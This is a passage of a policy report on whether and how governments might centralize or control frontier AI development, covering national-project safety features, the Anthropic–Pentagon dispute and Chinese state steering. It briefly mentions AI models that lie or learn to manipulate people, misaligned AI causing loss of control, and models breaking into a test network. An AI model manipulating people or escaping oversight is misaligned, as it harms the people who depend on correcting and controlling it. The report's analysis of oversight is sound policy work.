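Aschenbrenner gave dates, and his technical forecasts have held up well. He expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. He also expected AI to bring in more than $100 billion a year for big technology companies. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), so the industry has very probably passed his figure.

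He expected AI to start automating software engineering widely in 2027 or 2028, but some of this came early. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, though humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The frightening demonstration has also happened. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help, although nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error had given the models extra access.

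The political forecast is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner thought that officials would start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one in November 2024. Two years later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete under separate owners. The three main bills before Congress, as Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would create a regulator that could block dangerous models rather than merge the companies.

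The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes Stargate, a data-centre programme centred in Texas, as a step toward the Project. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peaks, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today, and investors have committed roughly that much to Stargate. But Stargate is a private venture led by OpenAI and lacks the Project's chain of command.

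Aschenbrenner could still be right, since he allowed until 2028 for the Project to begin. He expected AI to be rapidly improving itself by 2028 or 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. On that schedule, the government would have to step in at the very end, which he considered the most chaotic time to do it.

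### DeepCent and the zone at Tianwan

In *AI 2027*, China merges its laboratories first. By mid-2026 in the story, it has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and its best company, DeepCent (a fictional stand-in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others), is six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary has always distrusted software companies, but the hawks in his party persuade him to nationalize AI research. At first the companies share only ideas. By the end of the year they are sharing model weights and dividing the work between their data centres, and the best researchers have joined a collective led by DeepCent.

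The state builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure housing and offices for the researchers. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and the zone gets more than 80 percent of new chips, a share that rises above 90 percent by the end of the year. The rest of the country's compute is used for other purposes, such as social media recommendations, or is scattered among small clusters.

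Aschenbrenner's Project needs money from Congress and at least a show of consent from the companies, while the Chinese merger in AI 2027 only needs the country's leader to change his mind. In reality, Beijing has not merged its AI companies in this way. The zone helps with security. When the United States launches cyberattacks in early 2027, they do no serious immediate damage because the zone has cut its outside connections and separated its internal systems. The zone does less to help China catch up, because pooling chips lets a country use them better but does not give it more of them. In February 2027 the zone has computing power equal to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips, while OpenBrain has twice as much and the other American companies together have five times as much. DeepCent gets its big boost by stealing Agent-2.

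### A national project with a brake

If the United States did centralize AGI development, someone would have to decide how to run it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, took up that problem without judging whether centralization was likely or wise. She promised four priorities but set out only three: find out how hard it is to align AI, keep the option of giving up the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. From interviews with experts in AI safety and governance she then drew seven safety features:

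- Reporting rules that alert the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability, along with a protected channel for staff who disagree.
- Pause rules that let even junior technical staff stop a training run.
- A board of civilian experts that can forbid the project to train a model or use it internally.
- An audit team, and a separate team that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
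- A division that tracks rival countries' progress and plans for crises.
- A project to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI.
- A plan for automated research, with limits on how much authority people may hand to AIs.

Suppose an engineer thinks a model in training is learning to manipulate people. She tells a designated colleague, who stops the run. He has had no contact with the model, in case it can already manipulate people. After the stop, she might have an hour to write a justification for the audit and risk teams. More senior people must approve a longer pause, and the board makes the final decision. The President can also order a halt, but only through the same colleague, because the data centre has no outside connection.

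The board also votes at four checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before anyone uses the model internally, and before the model gets new permissions. At each one, the technical team has to show that it is safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board has to agree. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, a majority too small to pass under a two-thirds rule.

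Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that nobody could yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so following her rules would delay AGI. She thought the project should accept the delay. Politicians who had founded a project to beat China probably would not accept it, and Congress could repeal the act that would give the board its power.

She said little about concentration of power, which she put outside the paper's scope in a footnote, but she added that it deserved serious consideration and that a few companies already posed the same risk. She proposed limiting the board to technical safety to keep it from becoming too powerful. She also wanted a crisis plan for a coup by project insiders, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention, and suggested that the project might accept more risk of concentrated power than of irreversible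 loss of control.

She modeled the appointments on those of the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The President nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. Such a board could stop a model that disobeyed people, but a model that obeyed the President perfectly would count as safe whatever he told it to do, and the board would have no say in his orders.

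### An allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wanted several countries to share control. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he modelled the project on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States led, allies shared the cost and Lockheed Martin was the main contractor. He mentioned Intelsat, the satellite venture, as a more civilian example. In a pilot, the partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If the pilot worked, they would build a bigger cluster every year or two. They would then bring the remaining companies into the project and finally negotiate with adversaries, who could inspect it but not join.

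Under Belfield's proposal, the partnership would get the newest chips first, and eventually perhaps all of them, and resell them when the next generation arrived. It would not buy the companies, which would cost trillions. They could still train their own models, but not at the frontier. Licensed companies and agencies in each country could adapt the partnership's models and sell access to them, much as power stations run on fuel from a central uranium enrichment plant.

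Belfield ranked private companies, a US national project and a US-led allied project on seven properties:

| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding a race, war and misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

These are one researcher's judgements, and he noted that the field had reached no consensus. He ranked the purely national project first only on security and last on misuse, including misuse by a government against its own democracy.

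The allied project is less likely to be misused because more people have to agree to each decision. It would be hard to persuade several governments to support a secret surprise attack. But Belfield expected the United States to make the decisions and only notify or consult its allies, since it would not risk being outvoted. The allies' main power would be to complain or leave. This would give them some influence early on, because the United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and money from other countries. But Belfield doubted that East Asian allies that depend on the United States for defence could act independently.

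Once the partnership had first claim on the best chips, a laboratory could refuse the government only by giving up frontier AI. That would be close to a merger, even if the laboratory's shareholders still owned all of it. Belfield acknowledged that this would concentrate power further and asked for strong oversight by Congress and the courts. He also argued, correctly, that rising costs had already limited frontier AI to very few companies, but four or five companies can still expose one another's misconduct.

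### Would one project race less?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines whether to merge the laboratories at all. It defines centralization as having only one western project that trains frontier models from scratch, so strict regulation of several companies does not count.

They agreed that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies but thought the gain might be small, because a government could slow several companies through regulation, and competition gives companies reasons to examine each other's models and publish safety research. They were unsure how a merger would affect China. Pooling compute might give America a longer lead and so more time to pause later. But China might respond with a merger of its own, and a government that had centralized in order to win would find it politically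 hard to stop at the crucial moment.

One reader had seen no such race to the top, and said that most of the companies' safety policies were weak and that some companies had none. The reader later added that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers kept using them because they were more capable. Someone who seems to be one of the authors accepted part of this and admitted to growing worry about racing, but still guessed that two projects were better than one or six. So Davidson and Hadshar seem to differ from their critics mainly over whether to keep a second or third project, and few people in the discussion defended unrestricted competition.

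### More projects, more chances to lose control

The same reader also argued that, even without a race, more AGI projects would mean more chances of building a misaligned AI. One such AI could be fatal, because destroying is easier than protecting. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of producing a catastrophic AI, the chance that at least one does so is 14 percent with three projects and 26 percent with six.

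These numbers assume that companies fail independently. Companies that train similar models in similar ways would probably fail in similar ways, so the extra risk should be smaller than this. A single project would also take the risk many times, since it would train one model after another. The advantage of a merger is that one body could decide to stop training new models.

The reply was that one good project might save the others. It could find an alignment method that works on very capable models and share it, or prove by experiment that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power, which would frighten everyone into being careful. If five projects build AGI and two of them have solved alignment, some misaligned AIs will certainly exist, but so will aligned ones that could help contain them. If there is instead a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving alignment, there is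 a 60 percent chance that the only AGI is misaligned. Which is better depends on whether the aligned AIs can protect people from the others. The respondent thought the good project would prevail at the capabilities of the time and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of losing control of AI as high under a US national project and equally high in a lightly regulated private market. It rates the national project much better on misuse by rogue actors, but worse on war and on lasting authoritarian rule. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon, and they want an international agreement that could halt frontier AI altogether.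 If they are right, a merged project helps with loss of control only if it is willing to stop, which is probably not true of a project that exists to win a race.

### Security and speed

Security is the best argument for one project. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Aschenbrenner thought security alone justified a government project, because no private company could hold off a determined Chinese effort to steal the model weights. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and priority access to help from the intelligence agencies.

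Davidson and Hadshar answered that a national project would also be a more tempting target and might attract serious attacks sooner. It might also give spies more people to recruit, if three laboratories with 100 employees each became one crash programme with 1,000. A reader replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. If a thief has a 50 percent chance of stealing the single project's model, and a 33 percent chance against each of three projects because he must divide his efforts, he has a 70 percent chance of getting at least one of the three models. Another reader objected that Davidson and Hadshar were comparing a strong merged project with weaker separate ones. This reader argued that, at the same level of capability, China would want the weights equally badly and the merged project would guard them better. Davidson and Hadshar maintained that a visible national commitment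 would itself make China try harder.

The readers are probably right that a single project would be harder to steal from. But security requires a merger only if several projects can't be made secure enough, and one author thought that the government could protect two to five projects against most attacks by states. The agencies can do much of this work without a merger. In *AI 2027*, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team while the company is still private. The case for a single project is strongest if there are too few of these staff to protect several.

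Nobody could say with confidence whether a merged project would be faster. It would have more compute, but also more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. One reader expected a massive slowdown and cited nuclear fusion, where there were many designs in the 1960s but progress nearly stopped after one faction won the funding for its large reactors. Others replied that fusion had needed better materials. The Manhattan Project doesn't settle the question either because, according to the first reader, hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it.

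People who fear losing control of AI may count a slowdown in favour of a merger, though those who fear China will count it against one. Davidson and Hadshar did not want delay caused by bureaucracy, because it would also make the project less competent, but they thought it reasonable to welcome such a delay. A single project would be easier to pause, since fewer people would have to agree.

### Power in one place

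Forethought's main objection to a single project was that it would concentrate power. If the project had no rivals, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. And it would be closer to the government, because the President can be more involved in one project than in five. Forethought concluded that these changes would raise the risk of a coup, partly because few people could detect that someone had trained the models to serve a small group.

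The law might help by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But without rivals, the project would not need to sell good products to survive. It would share its models only because a rule required it to, and those in charge could change that rule. The paper identifies no plan that would clearly restrain such a project once it was powerful.

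A common argument for a single project is that nobody wants several private owners of a weapon of mass destruction. Aschenbrenner likewise argued that the United States does not keep its nuclear arsenal in check by letting companies have their own. The comparison is weaker than it looks because superintelligence would also do research, give advice and run businesses, so people without access to it would lose far more than people without a bomb. Davidson and Hadshar wanted to restrict the most dangerous uses while keeping several developers.

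Another reader argued that concentrated power matters only if humans stay in control of the AI, and would prefer almost any human group in charge to none. The strength of this argument depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which Davidson and Hadshar put below 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could accept everything they wrote about power and still want a merger if it made misalignment less likely.

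They thought it very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad, but their best guess was "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power. They said they could be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation failed to restrain racing companies, or if China responded less than they expected. Still, they were firm that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. They also thought that how well a project was run mattered more than the number of projects.

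They rejected the claim that a merger would happen anyway. They argued that rising costs would reduce the number of companies, but not necessarily to one, and that a government could get what it wanted through contracts. If one laboratory pulled far ahead, a law could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Events in the two years since then fit their view better than Aschenbrenner's, because the US government has become much more involved without merging any laboratories, although his deadline has not passed.

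One proposed compromise would have a central project do only the initial training, safety tests and closely related research. More than five companies would then adapt the models and sell them. This would end the Western race to train ever-larger models while leaving customers a choice of sellers. But the sellers would all depend on the project for models, and if the government told the project to cut off a company, that company would have no other supplier.

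## Government control without ownership

A government can direct an AI company without buying it or merging it with its rivals. American officials have several legal powers to do this. Congress created most of them with steel mills, arms makers or foreign spies in mind. In 2026 the Trump administration used some of these powers on AI companies and threatened to use others. How much control each power gives depends on whether the company can decline, who else in government has to agree, and how much of the action a court will undo.

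### The American levers

The mildest form of control is procurement, the government's power as a customer. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use" of the model. He could do this on his own authority. The clause binds only companies that choose to sign such a contract, and a large laboratory that refuses loses little direct revenue. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and by the third quarter of 2026 the company took in nearly that much every day.

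A company and the employees involved also need security clearances to do classified work, and the executive branch can grant or withdraw them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have rarely questioned a refusal since. Officials can't use a clearance to make a company do anything, but they can set conditions on its foreign investors, its buildings and its staff, as the White House does with OpenBrain in *AI 2027*.

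The Defense Production Act goes further, because it can make an unwilling company accept an order. Presidents have delegated this power to their departments, so the Pentagon can put its order at the front of a supplier's queue without asking Congress, though it must still pay. The regulations normally let a supplier turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who rejects its usual terms of sale. A laboratory could argue that both exceptions apply to an order for a model without its usual restrictions. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory, adds that the government could not specify the model it wanted, because nobody can predict exactly what a training run will produce.

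The government can also use the act to make companies report information. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large compute clusters, though President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. But the act does not let the government seize a company. Its requisition powers lapsed in 1953, the year after the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills on his own authority. Congress could pass a law allowing a seizure, but the Constitution would require just compensation, which for the leading AI companies could be trillions of dollars.

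Two laws allow the government to exclude a company from federal procurement by designating it a supply-chain risk. One covers the Pentagon's national-security systems, and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal procurement, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Under the Pentagon's law, the secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. No judge or legislator has to approve the exclusion in advance. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey 2026) notes that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The threat of a designation might pressure a company into working for the government,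 although the designation itself can't require it to.

Export controls can stop a company from supplying foreigners. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send a technology abroad, and it can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without a general rule. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States also counts as an export, so controls on model weights would also affect a laboratory's own staff. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May the Trump administration announced its repeal. The government generally does not have to compensate companies for lost sales, and Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Export controls may therefore give officials more say over releases, with less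 supervision, than any other tool, although they affect domestic customers only indirectly.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad. He needs no advance approval, and Congress can end the emergency only with a resolution that he can veto. He could use the act to cut an AI company off from foreign investors or customers. It does not let him make the company build something or control a purely domestic sale.

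Officials stationed inside a company can't compel it to do anything just by being there, but they can see what it is doing in time for the government to use its other means of control. They need a law, a licence condition or the company's consent to be there. The closest equivalent in American AI is voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it first, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed. The Cairo Review notes that the department took down its web page about the last three companies shortly after publishing it, and describes this as a sign of how contested the arrangement was.

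These powers also have a practical limit, which jhallard illustrates with a thought experiment in which a determined government gets past every legal obstacle. The government first wins access to a model the company has already built, which is out of date within months. It then demands the newest model, finds that the refusals are part of the training, and forces the company to make a version without them. Safety researchers resign and investors become alarmed. By the time the government is supporting the company with loan guarantees in return for board seats, the best models come from somewhere else.

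The argument is strong for the laboratories of early 2026, where a few rich and opinionated researchers were very important and could join a rival within a week. It is weaker if the government pressures every laboratory at once, since the researchers would have nowhere better to go, and it weakens further as AI takes over their work.

### Anthropic's two red lines

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and by March 2025 the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District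 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate that AI could combine the small pieces of information an agency can lawfully gather about millions of people. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

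The Pentagon answered that commanders, acting within the law, should decide how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use.

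Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case more moderately than its own officials did. He argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a military cannot plan if a supplier it relies on for critical missions keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good argument for choosing another supplier, but the Pentagon went well beyond that.

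On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

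Agencies outside the dispute, including the housing finance regulator, also dropped Claude. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying they were "very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used both supply-chain laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the Pentagon's own law, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system.

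By then the government had given up much of its technical case. Michael's four-page memo had warned of back doors, but Anthropic showed that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was about whether it could trust Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, at a hearing in the other case, the government's lawyer said Anthropic might well draw new red lines later.

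The government had also retreated from Hegseth's boycott. Its lawyers told Judge Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary. Lin still struck down the boycott, the government-wide ban, and the designation under the Pentagon's own law. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

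The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the 2018 law, refused in April to suspend the designation and ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law covers the risk that any person, whatever their motive, may manipulate a product to deny its use. He considered it irrelevant that Anthropic has no off switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the military can't use old versions forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his fear that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down in the middle of an operation. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

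Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not think a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk Congress meant. She also pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between obeying the secretary and being listed as a national-security threat.

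The two courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions under different laws. Anthropic's refusal of the clause is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why a housing regulator had to stop too. Lin's finding of retaliation fits the evidence on the broader ban much better. Katsas's point about future versions is true of every company that trains a model. If it is enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon can threaten any AI supplier that insists on its own terms.

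Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, it objects to "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but other agencies and the contractors' other customers may use Claude.

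### Early access, Fable 5 and cryptography

The Pentagon dispute was about how the government could use a model, but by the summer officials were also trying to influence who else could use one. In late May the White House pulled back an executive order on frontier models, and in June it issued a slightly different version. The order sets up a voluntary 30-day channel for companies to give the government access to a model before release, with classified tests and a promise of confidentiality. It rejects any licensing system.

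The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and constant consultation about big launches, regardless of the order's terms. This is easy to believe because the companies need federal help with chips, power and permits, and the President had just banned one of them from the whole government. A voluntary channel can become hard to refuse in these conditions, even if the order's text stays the same.

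The first serious disagreement over a release came almost immediately. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos 5 model, on June 9. The government then ordered a temporary restriction on access to it. Officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, but Anthropic said they gave no specifics. According to public reports, Amazon Web Services had alerted the officials. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction.

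The government may have been right about the danger, but nobody outside it could tell, and it was unclear which official had the authority to decide. The Cairo Review describes a process improvised by intelligence agencies, the White House, Anthropic and its cloud provider. The restriction was temporary, and by December Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public. But there was still no settled procedure for the next dispute, in which a company might again have to argue against evidence it cannot see.

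The episode also showed the influence of cloud companies. They run the models and can watch for misuse, so officials take their warnings seriously. If a cloud company cooperates with a restriction, a laboratory that wants to resist has to find other data centres as well as fight the restriction in court.

In early December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). The companies had themselves told the government about weaknesses their models had found. The agency has an interest in keeping such findings from criminals and foreign states, but because it also breaks codes, it has a motive to leave some weaknesses unrepaired.

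The companies answered on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

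The companies partly refused, so the agency got some of the secrecy it presumably wanted but not control of the research. Because the agency had made a request, the companies had no order to challenge and could bargain over the terms. The public has even less information than in the Fable 5 case, because any account of the weaknesses detailed enough to judge would also help attackers.

### Bills that would make the powers formal

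Members of Congress have proposed replacing some of these ad hoc arrangements with law. All three main bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force, according to Transformer. Two would give the government kinds of control that it now gets only by agreement or pressure.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a simple example of release authority, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company could still refuse to make changes, but then it could not sell the model.

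The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Evaluators inside a company could see unreleased models that pre-release testing may miss, as it does in *AI 2027*. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the company's views.

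Neither bill is law. The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers before then.

Companies might prefer even a strict licence to a repeat of June. A licensing law names the official who decides, and a company can normally ask a court to review a federal agency's final decision. The public also benefits, because Congress can question a regulator about a recorded decision more easily than it can reconstruct a series of phone calls. But a licence gives officials permanent power over a company's income. An administration that wanted a favour could delay approval of an unrelated model without putting the request in writing.

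### How China steers its companies

Chinese officials have had most of these powers for years. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of shaping opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. This gives the state much of the authority over releases that policymakers in Washington are debating.

The government also controls much of what the companies need. State-owned enterprises are building large computing platforms, and the new five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services, model evaluation and national monitoring. The Cairo Review calls this steering. A company that wants chips and big customers has good reason to follow official priorities before anyone orders it to.

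The Chinese Communist Party can influence companies through party branches, which its constitution calls for in any enterprise with at least three party members. The state also holds small stakes with special rights in some internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The US government's far larger stake in Intel does not give it the right to appoint a director.

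A government can punish a company's open defiance without taking it over. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a record share sale by the payments company Ant Group less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. Other founders could see that public criticism might bring similar consequences.

Beijing has reasons not to nationalize its AI laboratories. The best ones depend on open research, commercial customers and engineers who could work elsewhere. If the state seized a laboratory and the researchers left, it could fall behind even with plenty of state compute, an argument jhallard also makes about America. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved with the military, though outsiders cannot easily check this. It concludes that China may be further from formal nationalization than many Americans assume, although the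 Chinese state directs its companies more closely than Washington directs American ones.

### What might lead to seizure

The Cairo Review lists conditions under which each government might take harder measures, up to outright seizure:

| Pressure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model crosses a recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning | An American or allied laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold while China relies on private firms with other priorities |
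| Dependence | Frontier models become central to military operations | One company becomes indispensable and resists state guidance |
| Loss of sight | Officials learn of a major training run or release too late, or can't evaluate it themselves | Leading companies rely on foreign data centres or capital |
| Shock | A Chinese breakthrough, or signs that a rival has put frontier AI to military use | War or acute crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that cut off compute |
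| Accident | A catastrophic cyber or biological incident | A serious safety failure or political unrest that involves a model |

These are one analyst's judgements, and no government has yet faced this situation. Even under these conditions, the analyst expects Beijing to begin with tighter licences, mandatory access and more party involvement. In the United States, the analyst expects officials to demand information first, then a say over training and release, and then classified work and priority access. Officials would be expected to seize a company only if these steps failed or a crisis left no time for them. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which suggests that some in Congress want the option written down.

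The American and Chinese governments can each take the other's partial control over AI companies as a reason to tighten its own, even if neither wants to run an AI company. Chinese analysts treat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit a strategic technology. Many Americans think China's companies already effectively belong to the state.

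By these criteria, the United States in late 2026 is closer to seizing an AI company than it was a year earlier. The OpenAI models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network arguably meet the first condition. But the government responded to the models of 2026 with tests, requests and temporary restrictions, and it still has several companies to buy from. It would be more tempted to seize a company that was both far ahead of the others and unwilling to help.

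### The price of refusing

Anthropic refused the Pentagon and withstood the consequences because most of its customers had nothing to do with the military and because Judge Lin stopped the government from driving them away. It told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned share sale, but its revenue still grew by about 47 percent between the second and third quarters. A smaller firm, or one that depended on defence contracts, would probably have agreed to the Pentagon's demands.

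Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses that the company thought dangerous, but it could not stop the Pentagon from seeking them elsewhere. The government could refuse too, since it had other suppliers. By this report's definition, the company and the government had not merged in February 2026. But the government was not fully independent of Anthropic. Within weeks of the ban, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how agencies might use Anthropic's newest model.

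Companies may decline early access under the June order, at least on paper, but they would probably lose official goodwill. The Fable 5 restriction left Anthropic much less room to refuse. It could dispute the evidence in public, but to keep serving customers in defiance of the government, it might also have needed the cooperation of Amazon, which had raised the alarm. Anthropic lost sales and some control over the launch. Under the MONITOR Act, a company that refused would lose the whole market for that model. In China, a company can bargain quietly over how it carries out official priorities, but it risks its licence if it openly rejects them.

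The cryptography request has so far done the companies the least harm, although December 5 is much too early to know its full effect. In February, Anthropic answered alone, and the Pentagon had a new supplier the same day. In December, the NSA asked two competitors for restraint at once and they replied together, so it could not use one company's agreement to isolate the other.

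## Government shares in AI companies

A government that owns shares in an AI company has the same kind of influence over it that any investor has under company law. When a government uses statutes and contracts to direct the company instead, the company can refuse to sign or go to court. In 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all suggested that the public should own part of the leading AI companies, but the holdings they suggested were very different.

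### What a share gives its owner

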